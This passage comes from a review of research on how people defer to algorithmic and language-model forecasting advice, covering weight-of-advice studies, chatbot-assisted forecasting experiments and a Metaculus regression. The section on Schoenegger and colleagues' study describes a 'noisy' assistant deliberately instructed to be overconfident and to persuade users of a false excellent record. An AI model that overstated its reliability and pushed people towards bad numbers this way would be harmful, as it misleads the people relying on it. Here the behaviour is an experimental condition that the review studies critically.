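The terms cover three cases: the first person and the machine are both right, the second person rightly sides with the first, or the second person rightly sides with the machine. With h = 0.7 and m = 0.8, the total probability of being right is 0.826, compared with 0.8 for the machine alone and 0.784 for a majority vote of three people. The method also needs an average of 1.38 people per question, while a majority vote needs 2.42 even if the third person votes only to break ties.

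Berger and colleagues applied the rule to 52 yes/no questions from the second trial. They used 1,055 forecasts by 111 workers who had seen charts but no machine forecasts, and counted any forecast above 50% as a yes. The machine forecast was an average of ARIMA and another statistical method, which had turned out to be the best of SAGE's models. The rule was right about 10 percentage points more often than a three-person majority vote (95% interval 8.4 to 12.3) and used 28% fewer human answers. The workers agreed with one another much more than with the machine, so consulting the machine added more than consulting another worker.

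But the machine alone was more accurate than the rule. Letting people overrule it made the answers worse on average, unlike in the worked example, where their errors were independent. Berger and colleagues chose this model after the competition had shown it to be the best, so the comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. The comparison also ignores degrees of confidence, since 51% and 99% both count as a yes. Even so, the paid workers had less reason to keep their own opinions than the 2018 volunteers, who were better forecasters and had a worse machine. A weight of 0.14 that was reasonable for the volunteers would probably have been too low for a typical worker on these 52 questions.

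## Machine, human and combined advice on geopolitical questions

The volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition knew that the green line on their charts came from a machine. They gave it little weight, which could mean that they distrusted machines or that they were slow to take advice from anybody. To tell these explanations apart, researchers give people similar advice under different labels. On questions about world events, the label affects which adviser people say they want but has little effect on how much they revise their forecasts.

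### Human, algorithm or both

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events, saw advice and decided whether to revise. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of human and algorithmic sources to either one alone, whatever the subject. But these preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Participants responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how its confidence compared with theirs. Ana's question about the Bank of England is economic, so she might well say she prefers algorithmic advice, but the 40-point gap between her forecast and the AI's would better predict what she does next.

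*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), a registered plan for a further experiment, says that the advice in the earlier experiments came from the combined judgements of a crowd, whatever its label. This isolates the effect of the label, but it can't show how people respond to a forecast that only a machine would make, such as an ARIMA forecast that doesn't reflect recent news.

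Logg and colleagues did find that people moved further towards advice when it was labelled as coming from "an algorithm" rather than "other people". The type of human adviser may explain the difference, because Himmelstein describes the human source in these studies as an expert.

Labels also made no significant difference when the advice came from a real language model. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and then saw a GPT model's advice, labelled as coming from either an AI chatbot or a human expert. A written justification made no significant difference either, which counts against the idea that people discount advice mainly because they can't see the reasons behind it, though a 2023 model's reasons were probably less persuasive than a current one's. Whether the advice was correct also made no significant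 difference, so the students apparently had trouble telling good advice from bad.

When Himmelstein and Budescu later reanalysed their data with the two-stage model, they found algorithm appreciation on questions with long time horizons. Their original analysis had missed this effect, which appeared in the initial decision to decline, adopt or compromise. They found something similar in Logg and colleagues' data, where both professionals and lay people were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm. A few professionals may have copied the algorithm, but too few to raise the group's average noticeably. Testing for many effects in three datasets will produce some findings by chance, so the result about long horizons needs a fresh test. If it holds for forecasts several years ahead, people will be most willing to adopt machine forecasts on the questions where machines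 have the least track record.

### Revising half the time

According to Himmelstein, participants in three studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average. The average weight they gave the advice also depends on how far they moved when they revised. Someone who revises on half the questions, and moves 60% of the way to the advice each time, gives it an average weight of 0.30 rather than 0.5.

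That person also loses more accuracy than someone who always moves 30% of the way. Let b be the best weight on the advice and D the mean squared gap between the two forecasts, as before. A forecaster who uses a weight of w scores worse than the best possible blend by

(w − b)²D.

Suppose that b is 0.5. Ignoring the advice every time gives an excess error of 0.25D, and always moving 30% of the way gives only 0.04D. A forecaster who moves 60% of the way on a random half of the questions and ignores the advice on the rest has an excess error of 0.13D, the average of 0.01D and 0.25D. She gets about half of the available improvement and the steady forecaster gets 84%, so refusing advice half the time is a good policy only if she can tell when the advice is bad.

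### Letting forecasters choose their adviser

In the two geopolitical forecasting experiments in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants had to choose an adviser and request its advice before deciding whether to revise their forecasts. They tended to choose a human–algorithm hybrid when one was available, but they revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever adviser they chose. Having a hybrid available did not make them more accurate, contrary to the prediction in Himmelstein's plan.

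The lack of a gain may not be evidence about real combinations of people and machines. If the advice under every label again came from a crowd, the hybrid advice was no better than the alternatives, and choosing it could have helped only by persuading people to adjust their forecasts more, which it didn't do.

Letting participants choose their adviser also makes the advisers harder to compare. Assigning labels at random should make the groups alike in everything else, but participants who choose an algorithm may be more numerate or less confident than those who choose a person, and such differences could hide a real effect of the source. The result still agrees with the earlier studies, in which people received advice without asking for it.

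When requesting advice cost something, participants asked more selectively and gained more accuracy per request, but not necessarily more overall. Suppose advice would improve a forecaster's Brier score by 0.06 on each of five questions where she is unsure and by 0.02 on each of five where she is confident. If advice is free, she asks about all ten and gains an average of 0.04 per request, or 0.40 in total. If it has a price and she asks only when unsure, she gains 0.06 per request but only 0.30 in total.

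### The City Manager Game

Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment also compared labels, but on municipal questions. The 69 participants played the game for a university course. In each of 32 rounds, they read a card with background information, such as figures from earlier grant programmes, and made a forecast, then made a second one, usually after seeing advice. The second forecast counted for three quarters of the round's score, so they had good reason to use the advice.

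| Label on the advice | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average of the weight-of-advice ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Official ("enterprise") AI system | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The fitted weights are higher than the averages. They mainly reflect the rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, so participants must have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice in those rounds.

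The small differences between sources may not come from the labels. Every participant saw the labels in the same order, and each label appeared in only two rounds, with different tasks from the other labels. The tasks paired with the official AI system may have been harder to forecast unaided.

When participants saw advice from both AI systems together, they gave 0.37 of the weight to the official system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast. They had also given their own forecast 0.35 when they saw only the official system's advice. On these figures, adding the personal assistant's advice reduced the weight participants gave the official system but not the weight they gave their own forecast, though the tasks again differed.

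That attachment could lead to large errors. In some later rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri set the official system's advice so that its error cancelled the personal assistant's. Averaging the two would have given exactly the right answer. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they missed by an average of 24.9 in the last group of such rounds. The researchers roughly calculated that most of this error came from the weight people kept on their first forecasts, and much less from weighting the two AI systems unequally.

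In other rounds, people had to type a code before time ran out to see the personal assistant's advice. With four characters and ten seconds, they saw it in 51% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, they saw it in 20%, partly because more than half of the attempts failed. Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice, and three saw it every time.

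Some participants seem to have been in the habit of obtaining the advice and others of skipping it. In the two four-character rounds, 28 participants saw the advice in neither, 12 in one and 29 in both. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it each time, the expected numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. Most experiments display the advice automatically, so they can overstate the influence of an AI that people have to consult for themselves. If people give displayed advice a weight of 0.28, but have to obtain it themselves and do so only half the time, its average weight is 0.14, assuming they treat it the same way when they see it.

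### Telling people how accurate the advice is

Labels may have so little effect because they are weak clues to quality. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgement. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but used their advice no more than advice from the other sources. When the researchers stated how accurate the sources were, participants used advice from all of them more and favoured the more accurate sources, whatever their type.

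Among people advised by the same source, those who thought it more accurate followed it more. This is compatible with the finding that higher expectations of the combined systems made no difference, if the label changes expectations only slightly. Suppose that people who rate an adviser's accuracy 20 points higher out of 100 give its advice 0.10 more weight. A label that raises the average rating by 4 points should then raise the weight by only 0.02, which few experiments could detect. The link within sources may also arise because people who are unsure of their own forecasts both think well of their adviser and move further towards the advice.

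Across the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled, information about the quality of the advice was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave it. But people don't always rely heavily on advice they are told is good. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* cites a business forecasting study and an associative learning study that both told participants the algorithm's advice was good, yet the average weights were 0.28 and 0.25, respectively.

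Telling people how accurate a good algorithm is may also keep them from turning against it when it makes mistakes. Seeing how forecasts turn out can change whether people prefer an algorithm's or a person's. Harvey and De Baets (2025) found in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* that guidance on the accuracy of each could remove this effect. A forecasting website could give similar guidance by showing the AI's Brier score beside Ana's for the same past questions.

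### Accurate participants and algorithmic advice

These studies do not settle whether skilled forecasters behave differently from others. The main findings of Himmelstein and Budescu, the 2025 follow-up, and Cillo and colleagues describe their participants as a whole. Liu and Sinchaisri did not compare accurate participants with inaccurate ones, although each person's 32 initial forecasts would allow a rough comparison.

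*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports three experiments that did make the comparison, though not on geopolitical forecasts. Highly accurate participants did not rely more on algorithmic advice than inaccurate ones in any of the three, although an alternative measure of accuracy that included large outliers gave a positive relationship between accuracy and reliance. Participants relied on the algorithm more when questions were hard, whereas the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's volunteers seem to have given the machine slightly less weight on hard questions. These experiments therefore give little support to Abeliuk and colleagues' finding that better forecasters deferred about twice as much, but that finding came from a very different task and a much longer record of each person's accuracy.

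### Stated trust and actual movement

People's stated preferences about advisers predict which advice they choose. They say they prefer hybrid advice, and they choose it when they have to pick. In one of Himmelstein's earlier studies, they did so even though looking at advice reduced their possible bonus. A forecaster's opinion of AI therefore probably predicts fairly well whether she will consult a chatbot, but much less well how far she will revise her forecast after seeing the chatbot's.

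Feedback can affect people's choice between forecasts differently from their use of advice. In studies where people predicted an outcome from a set of clues, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' task with MBA applications, seeing results turned them away from algorithms. In studies where people extended a series of past figures, seeing results seemed to turn them towards algorithms. Harvey and De Baets noticed that the first group of studies had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the second had measured how people used advice. When they asked people to choose in a task with past figures, the disagreement disappeared. So someone who sees an AI make mistakes may become less willing to choose it over a person, but still adjust their own forecast towards its advice as much as before.

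Aydin and Malle suggest in *Dissociated Responses to AI* that people judge the content of advice separately from its source. In their two surveys, an AI's advice was as persuasive as a human's. If they are right, asking forecasters whether they trust AI measures their view of the source, while how they revise their own forecasts depends more on whether the AI's particular forecast looks plausible.

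Trust that comes from experience can also be misplaced. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* describes an experiment in which experienced participants tended to recommend whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the Pros won more questions than the AI team, but often by smaller margins, so forecasters who judged advisers this way would have deferred too little to the AI team.

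## Forecasters working with a language model assistant

In most of these experiments, the advice was a single number. People who forecast with a chatbot can ask for its reasons, argue with it, show it their own estimates, or never ask it for a forecast. Two studies let people work this way on forecasting questions. Both found large differences in accuracy, but it is hard to infer from them how much participants deferred to the chatbot.

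### Six quantities and three assistants

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, analysed forecasts by 991 people recruited through Prolific. On 21 November 2023, they estimated what six quantities, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, would be at the end of the year. Each participant had a link to a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and had to send it at least one message, but could send up to 25.

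Two of the three groups used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month, with different hidden instructions. The researchers told one version to reason like a superforecaster, starting from how similar cases had turned out and giving a range of uncertainty. They told the other, which they call "noisy", to take an extreme position, ignore past cases, admit no doubt and try to convince people that it had an excellent record. Neither version could search the internet, and the model's training data ended in April 2023. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

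Schoenegger and colleagues gave every group a chatbot because they wanted all participants to put in similar effort. The experiment therefore can't show whether having an assistant is better than having none. The researchers concede that it could be worse, though they think this unlikely.

Brier scores apply to probabilities, so the researchers needed another measure for these quantities. They took the distance between each answer and the truth, capped the most extreme 5% of values at each end, and divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They then capped the remaining outliers at three standard deviations. Lower scores are better. They had planned to cap extreme values only in the control group, but changed this after seeing that the groups' results on some questions differed by a factor of up to a thousand.

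The control group's average error was 0.89. People with the good assistant averaged 0.68 (24% lower), and people with the noisy assistant averaged 0.64 (28% lower). Both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between the two assistants was not (p = 0.39).

The researchers also gave each assistant only the text of the questions and recorded its forecasts. The good assistant's forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions.

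| Quantity | Good assistant's own error | Noisy assistant's own error | Control group | People with good assistant | People with noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
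| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI preprints posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

### The Bitcoin question

The hash rate is the enormous number of calculations that all the computers on the Bitcoin network together perform each second. Many participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. People with the noisy assistant were less than half as likely to give an answer that could have been the price, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher and much closer to the truth.

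Without this question, the average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the noisy one. The improvements over the control group become 41% and 29%, and the difference between the two assistants is statistically significant (p = 0.024). Leaving the question out seems reasonable, since it mostly measured whether people knew what a hash rate is. But the researchers decided to exclude it after seeing the data, and they say the difference between the assistants needs replication.

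The assistants' own forecasts on this question are also a poor guide to the advice people received. When asked directly, both assistants came within a factor of two of the true hash rate. Yet people with the good assistant did slightly worse than the control group, so many of them can't have copied a figure like that. Perhaps they never asked for one, or perhaps the assistant answered in exahashes, a common unit for the network, and they typed the number into a box that expected terahashes, which made it a million times too small.

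### Fewer wild answers

On the flights question, the noisy assistant's own forecast was 46% too high, yet the people who used it were the most accurate group by far. The assistant probably helped them avoid enormous errors. A few such errors would explain why the control group's errors on this question averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 1.00. An assistant that suggests a number of roughly the right size can prevent them, even if the number is a poor forecast.

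Suppose five people estimate a quantity that is really 100, and answer 90, 95, 105, 120 and 2,000. Their average error is 388 and their median error is 10. If all five instead copy an assistant's estimate of 146, the average error falls by 88%, to 46, even though four of the five become less accurate and the median error rises from 10 to 46.

Schoenegger and colleagues also compared the groups by medians, to see whether assistants damage the combined forecast of a crowd. Without the Bitcoin question, the error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the noisy one. It isn't clear whether these are median errors or the errors of median forecasts, but the noisy group did worst either way. The noisy assistant therefore seems to have improved the average while making the middle of the group significantly less accurate. In the researchers' plots, most of the noisy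 group's advantage came from having fewer answers at the limit for extreme values.

The most natural explanation is that many people moved towards the noisy assistant's bad numbers. This is the experiment's best evidence of uncritical deference, and the headline figure of 28% does not reflect it. But the evidence is indirect and comes from an unplanned analysis. Also, with the Bitcoin question included, the noisy group's median result was the best of the three (0.41, against 0.52 and 0.55).

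### What people were told and how far they moved

A deliberately bad assistant seemed to help people as much as a good one, but the similar gains don't show why either helped. People may have used both critically, taking useful ideas and rejecting bad numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a milder explanation, that discussing a forecast in numerical terms made people think harder.

Suppose the truth is again 100 and two participants would each have said 200 without help. The noisy assistant gives both of them 146. The first copies it, while the second distrusts the assistant, looks up last year's figure and answers 146 based on that. Both reduce their error from 100 to 46, although only the first used the assistant's forecast.

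To tell them apart, a study needs a record of each participant's first estimate and of the number the assistant gave. Liu and Sinchaisri had both. Schoenegger and colleagues asked only for final answers, so they do not report how far anyone moved. They do report how the assistants answered when given the questions alone. But they had set the model to vary its wording and numbers between replies, so a participant may have received a quite different forecast, particularly after telling the assistant her own view.

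The conversations would be better evidence. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues say they looked at chat logs and found people asking for forecasts and discussing them, as intended. They don't say how many people did this, or how often the final answer matched the assistant's. If the logs still exist, someone could count both. Some participants probably typed in their own guess before asking for the assistant's, so it would be possible to calculate the weight of advice for at least part of the sample.

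### Whether less skilled people gained more

In studies of consultants, call-centre staff, writers and programmers, language models had usually helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting. They measured skill with three yes/no questions: whether US petrol would exceed $4 a gallon by the end of the year, whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world, and whether Mike Johnson would stop being Speaker of the House of Representatives. Participants gave a probability for each and guessed the average probability other participants would give. The researchers ranked them on both tasks, combined the ranks and called the top half higher-skill.

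The less skilled and more skilled halves of the forecasters gained almost equally from the good assistant. In the regression, it reduced the less skilled half's error by 0.21, and the more skilled half's gain differed from this by only 0.004 (p = 0.95). But the standard error on that difference was about 0.06, so the experiment doesn't rule out a fairly large difference in either direction. The more skilled half's gain could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.33.

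Three questions are also very few for measuring skill, and these three were not very informative. Earthquakes of magnitude 5 happen somewhere almost every day, so the second question mainly tested whether people knew that. In the control group, the more skilled half was only slightly more accurate on the six main questions, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Since the skill measure barely predicted accuracy, we can't learn much from it about whether more accurate people use an assistant differently.

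A noisy measure also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose it places 60% of the truly better forecasters in the top half and 60% of the truly worse ones in the bottom half. Each half then contains both kinds of forecaster, so the difference between the halves is only a fifth of the true one. If better forecasters really gained 0.20 less from an assistant, the researchers would expect a gap of 0.04, which they couldn't have distinguished from zero.

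The first version of the paper reported different figures for the same participants. The more skilled half was significantly more accurate (p = 0.025) and gained 0.15 from the good assistant, compared with 0.24 for the less skilled half. That difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.10), but it was in the direction the researchers had expected. In the revised version it almost disappeared. Since the people and their answers had not changed, the figures must differ because the data were processed differently. A finding this sensitive to processing is not a firm basis for saying that skilled and unskilled people benefit equally.

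Even a firm finding that good and poor forecasters gain equally from an assistant wouldn't show that they defer to it equally. Suppose the assistant's forecast is 5 points too high. A good forecaster who was 10 points too high copies it, giving it a weight of 1, and improves by 5 points. A poor forecaster who was 30 points too high moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 25, giving it a weight of 0.2, and also improves by 5 points.

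The experiment's participants were ordinary Prolific users, and "superforecasting" described the assistant's instructions, but the experiment has since become known as evidence about elite forecasters. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites it as evidence that "human superforecasting accuracy improves by 23%" with language models, without loss of diversity. The 23% comes from the first version of the experiment's paper. The experiment's researchers warn that their skill measure can't identify consistently excellent forecasters. They also tested the accuracy of combined forecasts, which is different from diversity, and got mixed results.

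### Ming's three styles of use

Schoenegger and colleagues didn't compare people who had an assistant with the assistant alone. In the first version of their paper, they nevertheless claimed that human involvement improved the model's forecasts, but the revised discussion omits this claim. The neuroscientist Vivienne Ming did compare assisted people with the models alone, in a pilot study she released in July 2026. The 42 participants worked with language models on questions from the betting site Polymarket.

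The participants, many of them students from the University of California, Berkeley, had an hour to make ten predictions, Ming told The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, in *Neuroscientist*. They worked with several different models, some of them small. Afterwards, Ming sorted the participants into three styles. Most accepted the model's answer with little or no change. Others made their own guess first and used the model to confirm it. The rest, whom Ming calls "cyborgs", reasoned back and forth with the model, proposing an idea, getting an objection and trying again.

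The pilot reports Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

| Who made the forecasts | People | Brier score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned with the model back and forth | 9 | 3.8 |
| People without a model | – | 14.7 |
| Models without a person | – | 5.5 |

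Averaged over all 42, people with a model scored about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 for people alone and much worse than the 5.5 for the models alone. Some participants did extremely well with a model and others did worse than a coin flip, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that the models made little difference. Himmelstein and Budescu point out that averages can hide both people who copy advice and people who refuse it, and this seems to apply to conversations with a model too.

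Simply adopting the model's answer was a sensible policy for these participants, although Ming regards it as a waste of human ability. Brier scores on the usual scale were 0.147 for people and 0.055 for the models, so the best weighted average of the two forecasts would give the model a weight of about 0.73 even if their errors were unrelated. The weight would be higher if the errors overlapped, and would reach 1 if the mean product of the errors were 0.055.

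The adopters might have done better by adopting the model's forecasts more often. Ming describes them as matching the model, yet their score was nearly twice the models' average, and lower is better. An average participant who copied the model on about half the questions and forecast alone on the rest would have scored roughly the same as they did. But some adopters may have scored worse because they had weaker models or harder questions.

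The nine people who used the model for confirmation did far worse than people without a model. Their score of 31.7 corresponds to a typical miss of 56 percentage points, so they must often have been confident and wrong. A chatbot can find arguments for most positions, so asking it to support a guess may make a person more confident without giving them a better reason for it. Volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition also moved more readily towards machine forecasts that confirmed what they believed. But these nine people chose to use the model this way, and they may simply have been poor forecasters, because people with strong, mistaken opinions may be more likely to seek confirmation.

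### Traits and luck

According to Ming, the people who reasoned with the model stood out for perspective-taking (the habit of considering how things look to others), intellectual humility and curiosity. Neither cognitive ability nor their model's benchmark score predicted who would be in this group. Ming said in the interview that its members could be only modestly skilled at forecasting on their own and still beat the best models, even when working with a small open-source model.

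If this result held up, it would matter a great deal for deference, because the people who use AI forecasts best would not necessarily be the best forecasters. It also differs from selective use by skilled volunteers, where accuracy on earlier questions identified the people who responded to the machine's quality.

But the pilot is only weak evidence that cognitive ability doesn't predict success, because it compared just 9 people with 33 others. A comparison of that size can reliably detect a difference in a trait only if the difference is about a full standard deviation, which is large for psychology. If the nine had been half a standard deviation more intelligent than the rest, the pilot would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

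The participants worked in teams, but the analysis treats teammates as independent. People who sit together and discuss the same questions with the same model will tend to do well or badly together. If the nine best forecasters came from three teams of three, they would be closer to three pieces of evidence than nine, and one unusually thoughtful team could account for much of the link with curiosity.

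Sorting people into styles afterwards is also a problem if the person doing it knows the scores, or if the scores help to define the groups. Suppose 42 equally skilled people each answer ten different questions, always giving the likelier outcome 80%, and that outcome happens 80% of the time. By luck alone, the nine best would average about 7 on Ming's scale and the nine worst about 26, which is a large part of the spread between 3.8 and 31.7. Ming's groups probably reflect real behaviour to some extent, since one can see from a conversation whether someone argued with the model. A replication should have people label the conversations before the questions resolve.

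The claim that people can improve on the models rests on a particularly small difference in average score, 3.8 against 5.5. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 1 on that question if it happens and 81 if it doesn't, so one surprise changes her average over ten questions by 8 points and the average of a group of nine by 0.9. Two lucky forecasts among the group's 90 would therefore be enough to explain the gap.

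Some members of this group matched or beat Polymarket. Ming said that participants "didn't have time to cheat the system", but they had an hour for ten predictions, or six minutes each, and looking up a market price takes less than a minute. The model might also have found the price if it could search the web. A person who knew the price could match the market with little reasoning by submitting a forecast slightly different from it, as some models did on ForecastBench.

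### How common the best style is

The proportions also vary between accounts. In the pilot, the share was nine of 42, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 36% (wider if teammates behaved alike). In the podcast interview, Ming put the share at 5 to 10%. Worth's *vivienne ming wants to make you a cyborg* gives 5%, with the other two groups making up the other 95% of users. These lower figures may come from other work or a stricter definition, but the pilot doesn't support them.

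Ming also described an assistant she had trained to give only context and questions, never answers. With it, "upwards of 20%" of participants reasoned in the productive way, which is much higher than 5% but about the same as the pilot's 21%. An assistant that gives no forecast makes copying impossible, but it also removes the benefit of copying, which, judging by the pilot's figures, was considerable for average forecasters. Ming is preparing a larger replication and plans to register its analysis in advance.

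### From ordinary users to top forecasters

Both studies suggest that ordinary people often adopt a language model's forecast. Most of Ming's participants took the model's answer, and the medians in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment suggest that many people followed even an assistant designed to mislead them. Whether this helps depends on the model and on how bad the person's forecast would otherwise have been. Models have changed greatly since 2023. Wilson reports that Pros took six of the top ten individual places in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, down from nine in the spring. Schoenegger and colleagues warned that a person's contribution might be temporary, as it was in chess, where people and computers together were stronger than computers alone for only about a decade.

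Neither study selected participants for forecasting skill, and top forecasters would probably behave differently. Much of the gain in the 2023 experiment came from preventing absurd answers, and superforecasters are unlikely to make errors like giving the price of a bitcoin when asked for the hash rate. A rough estimate from the model would therefore help them less, and a persuasive but bad one could do more damage to their accuracy. Copying was a good policy for Ming's average participant because the models' Brier score was less than half the participant's own. It would be a worse policy for a forecaster about as accurate as the model, particularly one who could tell when to ignore it.

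A superforecaster might be able to spot the noisy assistant's faults. Its instructions told it to neglect base rates and be overconfident, and years of scored forecasts teach people to notice both. But the instructions also told it to hide these faults, and nobody has tested whether a superforecaster would notice them while answering twenty questions in an evening. Researchers could find out by giving the two assistants to people with long track records, asking for an estimate before the conversation starts, and saving what the assistant tells them.

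## Whether Metaculus forecasts moved towards language models after ChatGPT

The studies of chatbot assistants used students and ordinary volunteers, but one observational study covers more practised forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether Metaculus community predictions moved towards language models' forecasts after ChatGPT launched, and found no reliable sign that they did. This is weak evidence that Metaculus users ignored AI, because the test ends about two months after the launch and uses forecasts from models that did not exist yet. The paper also found that different models make similar errors, which is more relevant to what would happen if many forecasters deferred to AI than to whether they do.

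### Accuracy on 568 questions

Spiro collected yes/no Metaculus questions that had at least 20 forecasters and resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. Spiro gave three models each question's title and background text and had them reply with only a probability, without access to news or a chance to reason first.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks |
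|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |

The second column is there because Spiro questioned the models in 2025, when they could have learned many of the outcomes in training. Spiro therefore dropped 154 questions on which all three models gave the actual outcome more than 95%. But a model can also be confident and right because a question is easy. The two columns imply that the community scored about 0.04 on the dropped questions, so people found them easy too. Dropping questions because the models got them right also makes the models look worse on the rest, where two of them scored hardly better than answering 50% every time. (The columns don't quite fit the rule, either. If it removed only near-perfect answers, Claude's second score should be about 0.22 and GPT-4o's about 0.25.)

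Filtering questions by date avoids this problem. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about questions from the betting site Manifold and separated those that resolved before each model's training data ended from those that resolved later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on 70% of the earlier questions and 44% of the later ones. Leaks can evidently help a model a lot, so Spiro's first column probably overstates the models' skill and the second probably understates it.

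The community's score is also hard to interpret because Spiro doesn't say when the community forecasts were made. The easiest forecast to obtain for a resolved question is the last one before the question closed, and by then users may have had months of news that the models lacked. The score of 0.084 is better than the 0.108 that Metaculus reports for its community on questions resolved in 2021. Late forecasts could explain the difference, but so could easier questions.

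The date of a forecast can matter a lot. On 208 questions in Douven's data, Manifold's closing prices scored 0.098, while its prices on 1 June 2024, before any of the questions had resolved, scored 0.222. (About a quarter of the markets had no bets by then, so Douven used their opening price, usually 50%.) Two small models whose training data ended that month scored 0.362 and 0.381, so the market was well ahead of them even without later news. News that arrived after their training accounted for a little under half of the gap between these models and the closing price.

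The community and the models also may not have answered the same questions. Spiro says that all 568 had a community prediction, but later in the paper only 259 questions have both a community prediction and model forecasts. The community was probably more accurate than these models, since even with news summaries GPT-4o scored only 0.1883 on Lu's questions. But comparing 0.084 with 0.161 doesn't show how much more accurate it was, and is little guide to the systems that nearly matched the Pros in 2026.

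### The regression across ChatGPT's launch

To look for language models' influence on forecasts, Spiro used 179 questions that Metaculus published before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. For each, Spiro took the last community prediction before 1 November 2022 and the first after 1 February 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those dates, on 30 November 2022.

A simple comparison would be misleading. If the community moved towards the models' forecasts, both might just have been approaching the truth as evidence accumulated. Spiro therefore calculated three differences from the November forecast:

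- the shift, which is the February forecast minus the November forecast;
- the pull of the outcome, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the November forecast;
- the pull of the models, which is the models' forecast minus the November forecast.

A regression then estimated how much of the shift goes with each pull:

shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × pull of the outcome + 0.023 × pull of the models.

Suppose the question is whether a certain central bank will issue a digital currency by the end of 2023. The community says 30% in November, the models say 60%, and the bank does issue one. The outcome's pull is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and the models' pull is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, so the predicted shift is

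−0.015 + 0.061 × 0.70 + 0.023 × 0.30 = 0.035.

The predicted community forecast for February is therefore about 33.5%. The outcome adds 4.3 points, the models add 0.7, and the constant subtracts 1.5. If the bank does not issue the currency, the outcome's pull becomes −0.30 and the predicted forecast falls to about 27.4%, but the models still add 0.7 points.

The community's forecasts tended to shift towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20, p = 0.007). But when the regression controlled for the outcome, the models' coefficient was 0.023, which was not significantly different from zero (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073, p = 0.36). Spiro concludes that movement towards the truth "fully explained" the shift.

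The result rules out heavy deference by most of the crowd to forecasts like these, but it is compatible with substantial deference by a minority. The coefficient works like a weight of advice for the whole crowd. For an average forecast, it would be roughly the share of users who consulted a model multiplied by the weight they gave it. If a tenth of users had consulted one and given it the typical weight of 0.3, the coefficient would be 0.03, close to the estimate. If a quarter had done so, it would be 0.075, just outside the interval.

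Spiro acknowledges that the test was weak. If the true coefficient were 0.023, the study would have had a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise this to 80%, but they would raise it only to about 46%. Reaching 80% would require reducing the standard error from 0.025 to about 0.009, which takes around 1,300 questions.

### Two months with an early chatbot

The main problem is the dates, and more questions would not fix it. By 1 February 2023, ChatGPT had been public for two months, and it was of little use for forecasting. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported on launch day that ChatGPT would not try to answer questions about events after 2021. Some Metaculus users may have managed to get a probability from it, but many who tried would have got a refusal.

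Spiro's regression tests whether people moved towards forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. It could still detect a move towards ChatGPT if the early version would have given similar forecasts. Spiro found that the three later models' forecasts resembled one another, but that doesn't show that they resembled those of a much weaker predecessor.

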